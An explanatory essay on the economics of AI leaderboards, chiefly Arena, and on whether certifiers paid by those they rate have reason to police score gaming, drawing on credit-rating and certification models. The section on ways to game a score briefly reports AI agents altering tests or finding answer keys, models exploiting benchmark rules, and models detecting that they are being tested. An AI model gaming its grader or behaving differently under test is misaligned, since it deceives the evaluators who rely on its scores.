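# Do AI evaluation platforms have an incentive to police gaming of their own scores?

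## How AI evaluation platforms score models and earn money

An AI evaluation platform scores AI models built by other organisations, known as developers, and publishes or sells the results. Developers quote the scores in launch announcements and use them to choose between versions of a model. Buyers, investors, journalists and regulators read the scores because they have few other ways to compare hundreds of competing models. Economists call a third party that vouches for the quality of someone else's product a certifier, a term that covers credit rating agencies and auditors as well as AI evaluation platforms.

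The party that gains most from a good score often pays the certifier. This arrangement is recent in AI. Arena, the best-known platform, had no commercial product until September 2025. By June 2026 it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, from customers that include several of the developers it ranks. Developers can raise their scores without improving their models. A platform in Arena's position might gain by stopping them or by letting them continue, depending largely on how the scoring works and where the platform's money comes from.

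### From test questions to a ranking

The older way to score a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, an early and much-quoted example, consists of multiple-choice questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) traces some of them to practice tests for American graduate admission and medical licensing exams. A model's MMLU score is the percentage of questions it gets right. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by such a score.

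Public benchmarks become less reliable over time because their questions end up in the internet text that developers use to train language models. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Some evaluators respond by keeping a holdout, which is test material that they hide from developers. Arena instead chose not to use fixed questions.

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor to the site types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking.

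A single vote records one person's liking for one answer. To turn millions of votes into a ranking, Arena gives each model a number, R, for its strength, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the gap between their numbers. On the scale used in competitive chess, known as Elo, the relation is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of their meetings.

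In chess, ratings also change after each game. A player's new rating is the old one plus a constant, k, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the chance of winning that the formula gave beforehand. With k at 4, a favourite who leads by 100 points gains about 1.4 points by winning and loses about 2.6 by losing. Chatbot Arena started with this method, but it suits chess players, whose strength changes over time, better than released models, which should stay the same from month to month. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry model, as it announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Bradley-Terry uses the same relationship between rating gap and win rate, but it fits all the votes at once to find the strengths that make the recorded results most probable, so the order of the votes no longer matters. Arena then scales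 and shifts these strengths to look like chess ratings, which doesn't affect the predictions.

Small gaps on this scale mean very little. Bansal and Maini noticed people publicly celebrating leads of 5 to 20 points. By the formula, a model with a 5-point lead beats the runner-up 50.7% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead does so 52.9% of the time. A trick that sways three voters in a hundred can therefore change which model ranks first. The scale is also purely relative, since it shows how often voters prefer a model to the rest of the field. When one developer moves up a place, another has to move down, so honest rivals have as much reason to complain about gaming as misled readers do.

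Voters can also prefer an incorrect answer. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by votes.

### Ways to game a score

Gaming means raising a score by means that do not raise the quality the score stands for. The main methods are these:

- A developer can test several unreleased variants of a model in private and publish only the best result, which will owe something to luck as well as to merit.
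- A developer can submit a model that differs from the one the public gets, as in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick that Arena, in a statement Willison (2025) quotes, described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference".
- A developer can train a model on the test items themselves, or on close copies of them.
- Anyone who wants a particular model to win a blind vote can first ask both models who they are, a trick that Bansal and Maini demonstrated on Chatbot Arena.
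- An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in many steps with software tools, can exploit the grader, for instance by altering the test or finding the answer key instead of doing the work.

An agent may cheat its grader even if nobody at the developer wants it to. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that AI labs found in 2026 that their models could score well by exploiting a benchmark's rules without having the matching ability. The same article reports that companies buying AI were no longer satisfied with standardised test results.

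The definition is less clear-cut than the list suggests. Arena releases some of its conversations and votes, and Bansal and Maini observe that Google trained its Gemma models on released chats, which helped them on the leaderboard. In October 2026, Arena's own researchers described a training method that used five million of its votes and lifted an image model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on its live text-to-image leaderboard.

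Training on Arena votes is not gaming if the score stands for what Arena's voters like, because the training raises exactly what the score measures. But if a reader takes the score as a sign of general ability, some of the rise does not reflect greater ability. The line between improvement and gaming therefore depends partly on how the platform chooses to describe the score to readers.

### Who pays whom

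Evaluation bodies differ a good deal in where their money comes from.

| Body | What it publishes | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Rankings from public votes, free to read | Paid evaluations for developers and other businesses; venture capital |
| Artificial Analysis | Benchmark results and comparisons of price and speed | Subscriptions and custom benchmarking for businesses, AI developers among them |
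| Scale AI (SEAL leaderboards) | Rankings from private questions and expert markers; since September 2025 also a voting site | Chiefly data work for developers; Meta has held a large stake since June 2025 |
| Epoch AI (nonprofit) | Benchmark results and research on trends in AI | Grants and donations; some commissioned work, including OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath |
| METR (nonprofit) | Tests of what AI agents can do and of the risks they pose | Donations |
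| ARC Prize (nonprofit) | Results on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, some of which it keeps secret | Donations |
| Vals AI | Benchmarks on legal, financial and other professional tasks | Evaluation services for businesses; venture capital |

An evaluator can be paid by the parties it rates (rated-party-pays) or by the people who use its scores (reader-pays). In credit rating, these are called issuer-pays and investor-pays. Arena and Artificial Analysis do some of each, since they sell both to developers and to firms choosing between models.

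The nonprofits avoid most of this, but they still have some ties to developers. An evaluator can test a model before its release only if the developer grants access. That access is valuable even when neither side pays the other.

Scale AI's main business with developers is supplying human-made training data, so it can earn a great deal from a developer without charging for a score. This is side revenue, meaning money an evaluator earns from a rated party for services other than the rating. Bansal and Maini pointed out that Scale named OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models, and argued that a firm that sells a client both training data and evaluation has an incentive to design tests that suit the client's models.

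The researchers also tested a case in which the evaluator acts in good faith but the same pool of experts writes the training data and judges the results. Two language models with nearly equal Arena ratings, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the experts of two rival firms. Each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, gave both copies 805 new queries, and had GPT-4o and Claude each judge the outputs. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of the comparisons with GPT-4o as judge, but only 39.1% with Claude as judge. Changing the judge moved each copy's simulated rating by about 44 points, more than twice the largest lead that people had been celebrating.

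The client's model gains in this set-up even though nobody cheats. The judges were language models rather than people, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure how large the effect is at any real company. Bansal and Maini wrote that they did not see the effect in the SEAL rankings of the time.

Scale's newer voting site, SEAL Showdown, opened in September 2025 and relies on a different group of voters, whom the company recruited in more than 100 countries. They get free use of expensive models instead of pay, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

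### Arena's business

Arena's founders turned their student project into a company in the spring of 2025. In the post announcing the change, LMArena described neutrality and its community's trust as essential to the business's success. LMArena (2025) announced that it had raised $100 million in May in a first round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, the University of California's investment office. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that the round valued the company, which had never had any revenue, at $600 million.

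LMArena began earning revenue with AI Evaluations, a product it launched on 16 September 2025 for "enterprises, model labs, and developers". Customers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's visitors, samples of the underlying feedback to check the analysis against, and a contract with delivery dates. In the same announcement, LMArena promised to keep the public leaderboard free to read and to score every released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also offered flexible prices to nonprofits and to developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

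Arena does not sell places on its leaderboard. Its leaderboard rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, list no charge for scoring a model, whether it is already public or a developer is still preparing it for release. The testing process differs between the two cases. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it does not pause or stop the test. It collects at least 1,000 votes, usually more, and publishes the score once it stabilizes.

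Arena shows unreleased models to voters under code names. It gives the developer the result privately and then removes the model from the site, though the developer may withdraw the model before the test is complete. Developers may test several variants this way, as Arena's capacity allows, and Arena also shares conversation data with them to help them improve their models. If a variant is later released publicly, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it collects enough new votes.

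A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before general release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model public within two weeks. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it has tested the public version.

Pre-release testing may take up a large share of voters' attention. Arena's rules require every battle to include at least one public model and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only, so up to 80% of battles can include an unreleased model. Arena was running pre-release tests before it introduced its paid product, AI Evaluations. By April 2025, it had evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 pre-release tests. A free private test gives a developer votes from real users on an unreleased model. Arena sells a similar service through AI Evaluations, in greater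 depth and on a timetable.

LMArena (2026) announced in January that its sales had passed an annualized run rate of $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after the launch. It also announced a new $150 million investment round, led by Felicis and UC Investments, that valued the company at $1.7 billion. LMArena listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with, and all three have models on its leaderboard.

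On 29 June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the company's run rate had passed $100 million. He also reported more than 82 million votes to date and over 10 million visitors a month. Arena's announcements combine revenue from labs and other businesses, so an outsider cannot tell how much comes from developers with models on the leaderboard.

A run rate projects a full year's sales from those of a recent period. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's chief executive conceded its income is consumption-based and not recurring. Customers pay for the evaluations they use and don't commit to paying for the year ahead. A large lab that became unhappy with Arena could presumably cut its spending within weeks, which gives big customers more leverage than the headline figure suggests. Businesses that buy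 evaluations to choose between models could presumably do the same if they stopped believing the results.

In October 2026 Arena raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). That valuation is about thirty times the annual revenue Arena reported in June. Investors who pay that much are counting on many years of future sales, which depend on developers continuing to pay and readers continuing to care about the ranking.

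Arena has also widened what it measures. Alongside its October funding, it released an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of agent work. The index covers actions the user never asked for, misattributed facts or statements, and false reports that a task is finished. In its funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, Arena argued that fixed tests fail once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party. Arena now sells itself partly on catching misconduct by models, but a platform can be good at that while taking little interest in how developers use its leaderboard.

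One product, Max, gives Arena a direct stake in accurate scores. Max is a router, launched in February 2026, that uses the community's votes to send each request to the model best suited to it. If gaming inflated a model's score, Max would send people to the wrong model, and Arena's own service would get worse.

### False scores, permitted practices and failures to look

A platform can go wrong in ways that differ a great deal in seriousness, and discussions of leaderboards often run them together.

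The most serious abuse is to issue a false score, one that the platform knows its own procedure did not produce. Secretly adding 20 points for a paying customer would be an example. This is fraud, or close to it, and outsiders can sometimes catch it by repeating the calculation. Arena has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so a crude alteration would carry some risk of discovery.

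A platform can also permit a practice that inflates scores even when every vote is real and the arithmetic is right. Private testing of many variants is the obvious example, and in 2025 it led to a public dispute over whether Arena's rules had distorted its ranking. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. There may be a good reason to allow this, because a developer that tests several versions on real people may well release a better one, but the resulting scores can still mislead readers.

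The platform can also fail to look for gaming. It may never check whether the model it tested is the one on sale, whether some votes come from people with an interest in the result, or whether an agent passed a test honestly. This failure is the hardest for outsiders to prove, because a platform that never checks has no findings to hide. The platform may not want to upset a customer, but it may also lack staff or not know what to look for.

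Tolerance here means a platform's choice not to look for, prevent, correct or announce gaming that it could deal with. It includes permitting certain practices and failing to look for gaming, and most of the argument about incentives concerns these rather than outright false scores. Neither requires anyone to lie, so a motive proves little about any particular platform. A platform may police gaming despite a strong financial reason to tolerate it, or miss gaming through carelessness without any such reason.

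## The view that reputation keeps platforms honest

A score has commercial value only while readers believe it. If developers could buy a high place in a ranking, readers would learn to ignore the ranking, and a high place would no longer help the developers who had paid for it. A platform that allowed this would make its own product worthless. On this view, a platform's future income gives it enough reason to police gaming.

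Arena's founders have described their business in these terms from the start. Besides calling neutrality essential to the business, LMArena promised in April 2025 that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". In its first funding announcement, it also promised never to put commercial interests ahead of trust or good science. *In The Arena*, Quinn's profile published by the Arena investor Felicis, quotes Angelopoulos as hoping to earn trust by letting anyone see how the site calculates its rankings. Any evaluator would make such promises, so they are weak evidence of how Arena behaves. The stronger argument is that Arena would lose money by breaking them.

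Arena's customers give it two reasons to keep its scores accurate. A lab that pays for a private evaluation to choose between two versions of a model could release the worse one if a score is inflated. And because the public ranking is relative, favouring one lab harms the other labs that pay Arena. Arena also has far more to lose than it did as a student project, because it now earns income from paid evaluations.

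### When a certifier refuses a bribe

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004) models how much future business it takes to keep a certifier honest when it can be captured, meaning bribed to give a favourable report.

In each period a new seller arrives with one product. Its quality, q, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and q is also the price that a fully informed buyer would pay. Only the seller knows q. A certifier offers to measure q and announce it for a fee, p. Measuring it costs the certifier c.

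Only sellers of good enough products gain from this offer. Suppose a seller with quality Q is indifferent between applying and not applying. The uncertified products then range in quality from 0 to Q and sell for their average, Q/2. Indifference means Q − p = Q/2, so Q = 2p. Sellers above that level apply, and the certifier's expected profit from honest work is (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period.

The certifier can instead offer a seller a false top score of 1. A seller with a poor product would otherwise get the uncertified price p, so it will pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. The certifier may receive only a fraction of the bribe's value, which Strausz calls λ, because illicit payments often take a roundabout form such as extra consulting work. Buyers discover the true quality once they use the product, and after one false report they never trust the certifier again.

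Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. A patient certifier has a high δ. The certifier refuses the bribe if

[δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

The left side is the value of all future honest business and the right side is the one-off gain from the bribe. Solving for δ gives the form in which Strausz states the condition:

δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

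Suppose that measurement costs nothing, the certifier receives the full value of the bribe, and the fee is 0.25. Half of all sellers then apply, and the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per period from honest work. The largest bribe is 0.75, which equals six periods of honest profit. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the future business is worth 9 × 0.125 = 1.125 and the certifier refuses the bribe. If δ is 0.8, the future business is worth 0.5 and the certifier accepts. The certifier breaks even when δ is 6/7, or about 0.857.

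A period in this model is one potential job. An evaluator that scores hundreds of AI models a year waits only days for its next job, so its δ should be very close to 1 and it should pass the test easily.

That conclusion depends on buyers discovering every false report at once. Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection would require a more complicated theory. A company whose new AI model disappoints may blame its own instructions or an unusual task before the leaderboard. The longer discovery takes, the less the eventual loss deters the certifier from taking a bribe, and the more bribes it can collect in the meantime. Strausz also assumes buyers know that certifiers can be corrupt. Models with trusting readers give less reason to expect honesty.

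The model covers neglect as well as bribery, because a captured certifier also saves the cost of measuring. One of Strausz's examples is a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease), mainly to cut costs. The government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in January 2002. The nearest equivalent for an AI platform is failing to look for gaming.

### Why honesty calls for high fees and few certifiers

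An honest monopolist would choose the fee of 0.25 in the example because it brings in the most profit. Strausz shows that a somewhat higher fee protects better against bribery.

Near the most profitable fee, a small increase costs the certifier very little. It also leaves better products among the uncertified ones, which raises their price, so a seller in that group gains less from a false top score. Raising the fee from 0.25 to 0.293 cuts honest profit by about 3% and the largest bribe by about 6%, but the δ needed for honesty falls only from 0.857 to 0.854. Low fees have a much larger effect. At a fee of 0.1, the certifier needs a δ of at least 0.918, because its thin margins leave it little to lose.

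A similar argument favours a single certifier. If two certifiers share the market equally at a fee of 0.25, each expects half of the future jobs but can still collect a full bribe on any one of them, so the δ required for honesty rises to 0.923. In Strausz's model, buyers understand this and distrust any certifier whose fee is too low to keep it honest. Competitors therefore undercut each other only down to the lowest credible fee, and at that fee only a certifier with the whole market has enough future income at stake to refuse bribes.

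Pooling many jobs also explains why sellers use an outside certifier. If ten sellers took turns and each relied on its own reputation, each would need a δ of at least 0.960 to resist lying about its product. The certifier has all ten sellers' future business at stake but can sell only one false report at a time. For the same reason, readers may trust a platform's score more than a developer's own test results.

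After the energy company Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required American accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. Strausz argues that this could make auditors less honest, because they would have less income to lose if they were disgraced. However, he notes that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, allegedly received lucrative extra work in return for favourable audits.

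Side revenue can therefore strengthen an evaluator's incentive to police gaming if the income depends on public trust, but it can also weaken that incentive if one client can withdraw the income and so has leverage over the evaluator. Both conditions apply to Arena's paid evaluations.

An evaluator can also make bribes less attractive by publishing less detail. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that less precise ratings limit the bribes a certifier can obtain, though they may reduce its profits. If a certificate shows only that a product is in the top group, for instance, buyers will pay for that group's average quality, so a bribe can't get the seller the price of a perfect score.

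### Why charging the seller can reveal more

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, conclude that if a certifier always reports truthfully, readers learn more when the rated party pays for the scores than when readers pay. Critics of rated-party-pays usually assume the opposite.

Their model has one seller, one buyer and two possible levels of quality. Suppose a quarter of products are good. A good product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 50 to make, while a poor one is worth 20 and costs nothing. A buyer who could not tell them apart would pay at most the average value, 40, so nobody would make the good product. A certifier that can test products at no cost to itself now enters the market.

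If the seller pays for the test, only sellers of good products have a reason to get tested. Buyers can therefore infer that an untested product is poor, so they learn the quality of every product even though the certifier tests only a quarter of them.

If the buyer pays, sellers of good products ask a high price, and some sellers of poor products copy them. The buyer then pays for a test some of the time. Constant testing would put an end to the copying, but without copying there would be no reason to test. The certifier earns most when the buyer is most uncertain, so it sets a fee at which half of the products offered at the high price are poor. The model's formulas give these results for the example:

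| | Seller pays | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a test | 50 | 20 |
| Share of products tested | 25% | 33% |
| Certifier's average income per product | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| What the buyer knows before buying | The quality of every product | At the high price, the quality of two products in three |

The certifier earns almost twice as much when the seller pays, so it prefers that arrangement, which also makes the market more transparent. Stahl and Strausz conclude that regulators don't need to dictate who pays.

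The assumption of truthful reporting limits what this result can show about gaming. Stahl and Strausz regard capture as a primary concern but leave it out, because how it relates to the payment method depends on the details of each market. They point out that a seller with a poor product would like to bribe the certifier whoever pays the official fee. So their argument supports seller payment only if something else, such as the fear of losing future business, already keeps the certifier honest.

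The benefit also depends on buyers noticing when a product has no certificate. Private testing of AI models hides much of that information, because readers who see one published score cannot tell how many others were not published.

### Credit ratings when the issuer pays

Credit rating agencies are the hardest case for the reputation view. Bond issuers pay for the ratings, and the main agencies gave high grades to mortgage securities that failed in the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, still argue that reputation normally keeps ratings sound and that the concern over who pays is largely "a distraction". Cooley had sat on the board of managers of Standard & Poor's ratings business and was a consultant to the company, as the paper discloses.

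In their model, an agency charges c for a rating that costs e to prepare properly. (Here c is the fee, not the cost of measurement as in Strausz's model.) A dishonest agency skips the work and issues random ratings. Investors see the truth at the end of the period and never use the agency again. With β as the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, honest work pays if

(c − e) / (1 − β) > c

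This simplifies to e < βc. If the fee is 100 and β is 0.9, the agency does the work properly as long as it costs less than 90. The condition doesn't depend on who pays.

Distrust can sustain itself in the same model, because an agency whose ratings nobody believes expects no future customers and so has no reason to do careful work. A new platform therefore has to win readers' trust before it has a reputation to protect. Cole and Cooley also accept that ratings mislead to some extent even when every agency is honest, because an issuer can withhold a disappointing rating.

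Proponents of this view attribute the failure of mortgage ratings mainly to regulation. Banks, insurers and pension funds faced rules that favoured or required highly rated securities. Some of these investors wanted more risk than the rules allowed, and a generous rating let them take it, so the pressure for inflated ratings came partly from the investors who used them. Something similar could happen in AI if a manager wanted a well-known score to justify a purchase and cared little about its accuracy.

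Cole and Cooley concede that, in the crisis, the agencies seemed to lose their reputation only for mortgage securities, a market that was very large at first and then shrank quickly. They write that the trade-off in that market was "tilted sharply in favor of deviating". Reputation offers weak protection when a product line is new, profitable, short-lived and easy for readers to separate from the rest of the business. An AI platform that opens a leaderboard for a fashionable new type of model could face similar conditions.

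### How a trusted certifier can cut corners

In *Intermediaries Revisited* (2012), the legal scholar Barnett accepted that certifiers need protection from competition to make honesty worthwhile, but argued that the same protection lets them do worse work. A new certifier needs years to build a record, and users who switch to it have to learn how to interpret its scores and accept the risk that it is less competent than the old one. Relying on a famous certifier also protects managers from blame if a decision turns out badly, which gives them another reason to stay with it.

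Because of these barriers, users will not abandon an established certifier over every lapse. Barnett expects the certifier to reduce its effort gradually, to just short of the point where users would start to leave. It could try to raise its price instead, but customers can see a price and put it in a contract, while effort is hard to observe and a single bad result may look like an honest mistake.

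With Strausz's numbers and δ at 0.9, future honest business is worth 1.125 to the certifier and the bribe is worth 0.75. The certifier refuses the bribe because it would lose all of that business if exposed. If it would lose only half, the expected loss would be about 0.56 and it would accept. Exposure has to remove at least two-thirds of future profits to keep this certifier honest.

The Enron scandal supports both sides of the argument. Strausz cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as a case of the public withdrawing its trust completely. Barnett points out that no new firm entered the market for auditing large public companies afterwards, and that four firms came to dominate it. The remaining firms learned that their clients had few alternatives. Barnett also finds no meaningful entry into bond rating after the financial crisis, despite widespread criticism of the existing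 agencies.

The two accounts partly concern different kinds of misconduct. Fear of ruin strongly deters a platform from selling a false score, which readers would be unlikely to forgive, but is much less likely to stop it from skipping a check that few readers know about. Barnett gives the example of Truste, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and reportedly reviewed their stated policies without checking whether the sites followed them.

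It is less clear how well Barnett's barriers protect an AI platform. A casual reader can open a rival leaderboard in seconds and for free. But a new voting site cannot quickly attract the large crowd of voters it needs, and developers have reason to quote whichever ranking their customers already recognise. Barnett sees a partial remedy in nonprofit and partnership structures, which limit how much managers and owners can gain from lower standards.

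### What one should observe if reputation works

If reputation keeps platforms honest, they should spend money on catching gaming before a scandal forces them to, and act against large customers as readily as small ones. Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised German organisation that tests consumer goods, used to order its samples directly from manufacturers. According to Stahl and Strausz, it began buying products off the shelf after finding that manufacturers were manipulating the samples. An AI platform could similarly test the version of a model that the public uses. It should also welcome outside checks, since a careful platform gains when readers can tell it apart from a careless one.

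If reputation keeps platforms honest, a platform's standards should be lowest when its margins are thin, when it doubts that it will survive, or when it runs a short-lived product line with a separate reputation, because it then has the least to lose. Established platforms with healthy profits should be stricter.

The two accounts should differ most clearly after a platform's scores turn out to be inflated. If Strausz's model describes the market well, readers will leave and the platform will lose more business than it gained from tolerating the gaming. If Barnett is right, the platform will correct the fault that came to light and keep most of its customers.

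## The view that platforms profit from tolerating inflated scores

The reputation view relies on readers to punish a certifier that publishes inflated reports. On the opposing view, an evaluator can profit from inflated scores if enough readers take them at face value and never ask what it stood to gain. A high score is then worth money to whoever receives it, deserved or not, and an evaluator that depends on that party's fees can take a share. Publishing inflated scores still puts the evaluator's future business at risk, but the gain may be larger than the risk.

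Economists developed this view after the financial crisis to explain why credit rating agencies had given their top grade to so many mortgage securities. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models both an agency's fee and its reputation, and derives the point at which the fee outweighs the risk to its reputation.

### What an agency does with a bad test result

An issuer has an investment to sell, such as a security backed by mortgages. It is equally likely to be good or bad, and nobody knows which. A good investment never defaults, while a bad one defaults with probability d. The agency has a test that identifies the type correctly with probability a, which lies between ½ and 1. Events run in this order:

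1. The agency posts its fee, f.
2. It runs the test, sees the result privately and offers the issuer a rating of "good" or "bad".
3. The issuer either pays f and publishes the rating, or refuses the rating and pays nothing. It then sets a price.
4. Investors see the price and any published rating, and decide how much to buy.
5. The investment pays out or defaults.

The right to refuse in step 3 follows the practice of the time, when issuers typically paid an agency only if it issued the rating.

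A share t of investors are trusting. They believe the agency always reports its test result, and they treat an unrated investment as average. The rest are sophisticated. They cannot see the test result either, but they know what everyone stands to gain and can work out when the agency would lie. Investors can have good reason to be trusting. Bolton and colleagues give the example of pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out, so they would gain little from careful research.

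If the investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied about its test. If it lied, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses future profits with a present value of L. The value of L is set outside the model.

Suppose the test result is bad. If the agency offers a "bad" rating, the issuer refuses it, because publishing it would only lower the price. The agency earns nothing now and keeps its future profits, L. If it offers a "good" rating, it collects f. The investment really is bad with probability a, and then defaults with probability d, so the lie comes to light with probability ad. The two payoffs are:

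- Report "bad": L
- Report "good": f + (1 − ad)L

Lying therefore pays if

f > adL

After a good test result, the agency has no reason to lie. It reports its results faithfully when its fee is below the expected reputation cost, adL, and calls every investment good when the fee is higher.

### Why trusting investors raise the fee

An issuer will pay no more for a rating than the rating adds to its sales. An earlier version of *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) assumes that an investor buys one unit of an average investment, or two if the risk of default looks low enough, and will pay up to the expected payout of each unit.

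Suppose the agency calls everything good. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and will not pay extra for it. The issuer can still sell two units to each trusting investor at V_G, the value of a unit to someone who believes the rating. Without a rating it could sell one unit to every investor at the average value, V_0. The most it will pay for the empty rating is the difference:

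maximum fee = 2tV_G − V_0

In an invented example, a unit pays 100 unless it defaults, bad investments default half the time, and the test is right 90% of the time. An investor who believes a "good" rating expects a 10% chance that the investment is bad, and so a 5% chance of default, and values a unit at 95. An unrated unit has a 25% chance of default and is worth 75. The maximum fee for an empty rating is 190t − 75. If the agency has future profits of 60 at stake, its expected reputation cost is 0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 27.

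When half of investors are trusting, the issuer will pay at most 20 for an empty rating, and the agency does better by staying honest. It can't charge more and inflate, because sophisticated investors would infer from a fee above 27 that the agency was going to lie, and without their business the rating is worth only 20. When 60% are trusting, the empty rating is worth 39 and the agency inflates. It switches from honesty to inflation at about 54%.

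Trusting investors bear the cost, each paying 190 for two units worth 150 on average. The issuer earns the same 75 per investor it could have earned without a rating, and the agency takes the rest. Bolton and colleagues find that the market as a whole does worse with an agency that inflates ratings than with no agency, because trusting investors buy too much and sophisticated ones drop out.

Better testing makes a lie more likely to be discovered, but it also makes a "good" rating more valuable to those who believe it, so it does not necessarily remove the incentive to inflate scores. In the example, raising the test's accuracy from 90% to 95% increases the expected reputation loss from 27 to 28.5. With a trusting share of 60%, it also increases the fee for an empty rating from 39 to 42.

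### Booms, large clients and failures that nobody traces

Bolton and colleagues expect credit rating agencies to inflate ratings more in boom times. When few investments fail, investors have less reason to do their own research, so more of them rely on the rating. Defaults that would expose an inflated rating also become rarer, and the agency has more securities to rate and more fees to collect.

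The second effect is weaker than it looks. If bad investments default a third of the time instead of half, the expected reputation cost in the example falls from 27 to 18. But unrated investments also look safer, which cuts the value of an empty rating from 20 to about 13 when half of investors are trusting. The agency comes closer to inflating its ratings, but it still won't do so unless the share of trusting investors also grows somewhat.

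The agency's incentive to inflate also depends on the stage of the boom. In a two-period version of the model, the agency's reputation is worth its second-period profit multiplied by a weight for how much the future counts. The agency inflates in the first period if that weight is below 1/(ad). With the numbers above, future profits must count for more than 2.2 times present ones to keep it honest. That is plausible when a market is starting to grow, but much less so near the end of the boom, when the agency expects little further business.

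A client that brings large or repeated orders has the same effect as a higher fee. Such clients dominated the mortgage market, where the American securities regulator found that 12 firms had arranged 80% of the subprime deals in its sample. Bolton and colleagues cite He, Qian and Strahan, who found that among securities sold in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, those from large issuers lost more of their value than those from small issuers. They also cite Faltin-Traeger, who found that the more of an issuer's deals an agency had rated in one half-year, the less likely it was to be the first to downgrade that issuer in the next.

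Under the formula, the agency has more reason to inflate ratings when failures are hard to trace. Bolton and colleagues assume that a default always reveals whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". If investors recognised the lie after only two out of three defaults, the expected reputation cost in the example would drop from 27 to 18, and the agency would inflate ratings even if half of investors were sophisticated.

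Griffin and Tang, whom Bolton and colleagues also cite, found evidence that rating agencies departed from their own methods when rating collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. The agencies ran a credit model on each deal and then adjusted the result, nearly always in the issuer's favour. The adjustments to the top-rated portion grew from 6% in 2003 to 18.2% in 2007, and deals with larger adjustments later had more downgrades. The 2009 version of Bolton and colleagues' paper reports a survey of 1,940 finance professionals, 11% of whom said they had seen a rating firm change a rating under outside pressure.

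It is hard to tell from this record whether rating agencies inflated ratings for profit or by mistake. Jeon and Lovo (2013) note in *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the research, that Fitch's model in 2007 assumed constantly rising house prices and would have broken down if prices fell by 2%. An agency that believed such a model would have inflated its ratings without meaning to. The pattern of ratings across large and small issuers is better evidence of motive, because a mistaken forecast of house prices should not favour clients for being large.

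There is also some direct evidence that investors trusted ratings. Adelino, in work that Bolton and colleagues summarise, compared the yields buyers initially demanded on mortgage securities with the securities' later performance. The yields predicted poor performance among securities rated below AAA but not among those rated AAA, as one would expect if buyers of AAA securities knew only the rating.

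### Building a reputation and then spending it

In Bolton and colleagues' main model, reputation is a fixed sum that the agency can lose. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) lets reputation grow and shrink, and its conclusion fits the reputation view less well.

As Jeon and Lovo explain the model, investors don't know which of two kinds of agency they face. One kind always tells the truth, and the other issues whichever rating will earn it more over time. An agency's reputation is the probability investors assign to its being the truthful kind, and the fee it can charge for a high rating rises with that probability. The agency earns nothing from a low rating, because a project with a low rating doesn't go ahead.

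An opportunistic agency can therefore gain by telling the truth at first, because a good record raises its later fees. But a false rating also sells for the most when investors trust the agency most. Mathis and colleagues find that if rating complex products is a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. Investors then see the bad results, and the agency's reputation collapses. So a long record of accurate ratings is weak evidence about how such an agency will behave next. Strausz's certifier, by contrast, stays honest as long as it has enough future business to lose.

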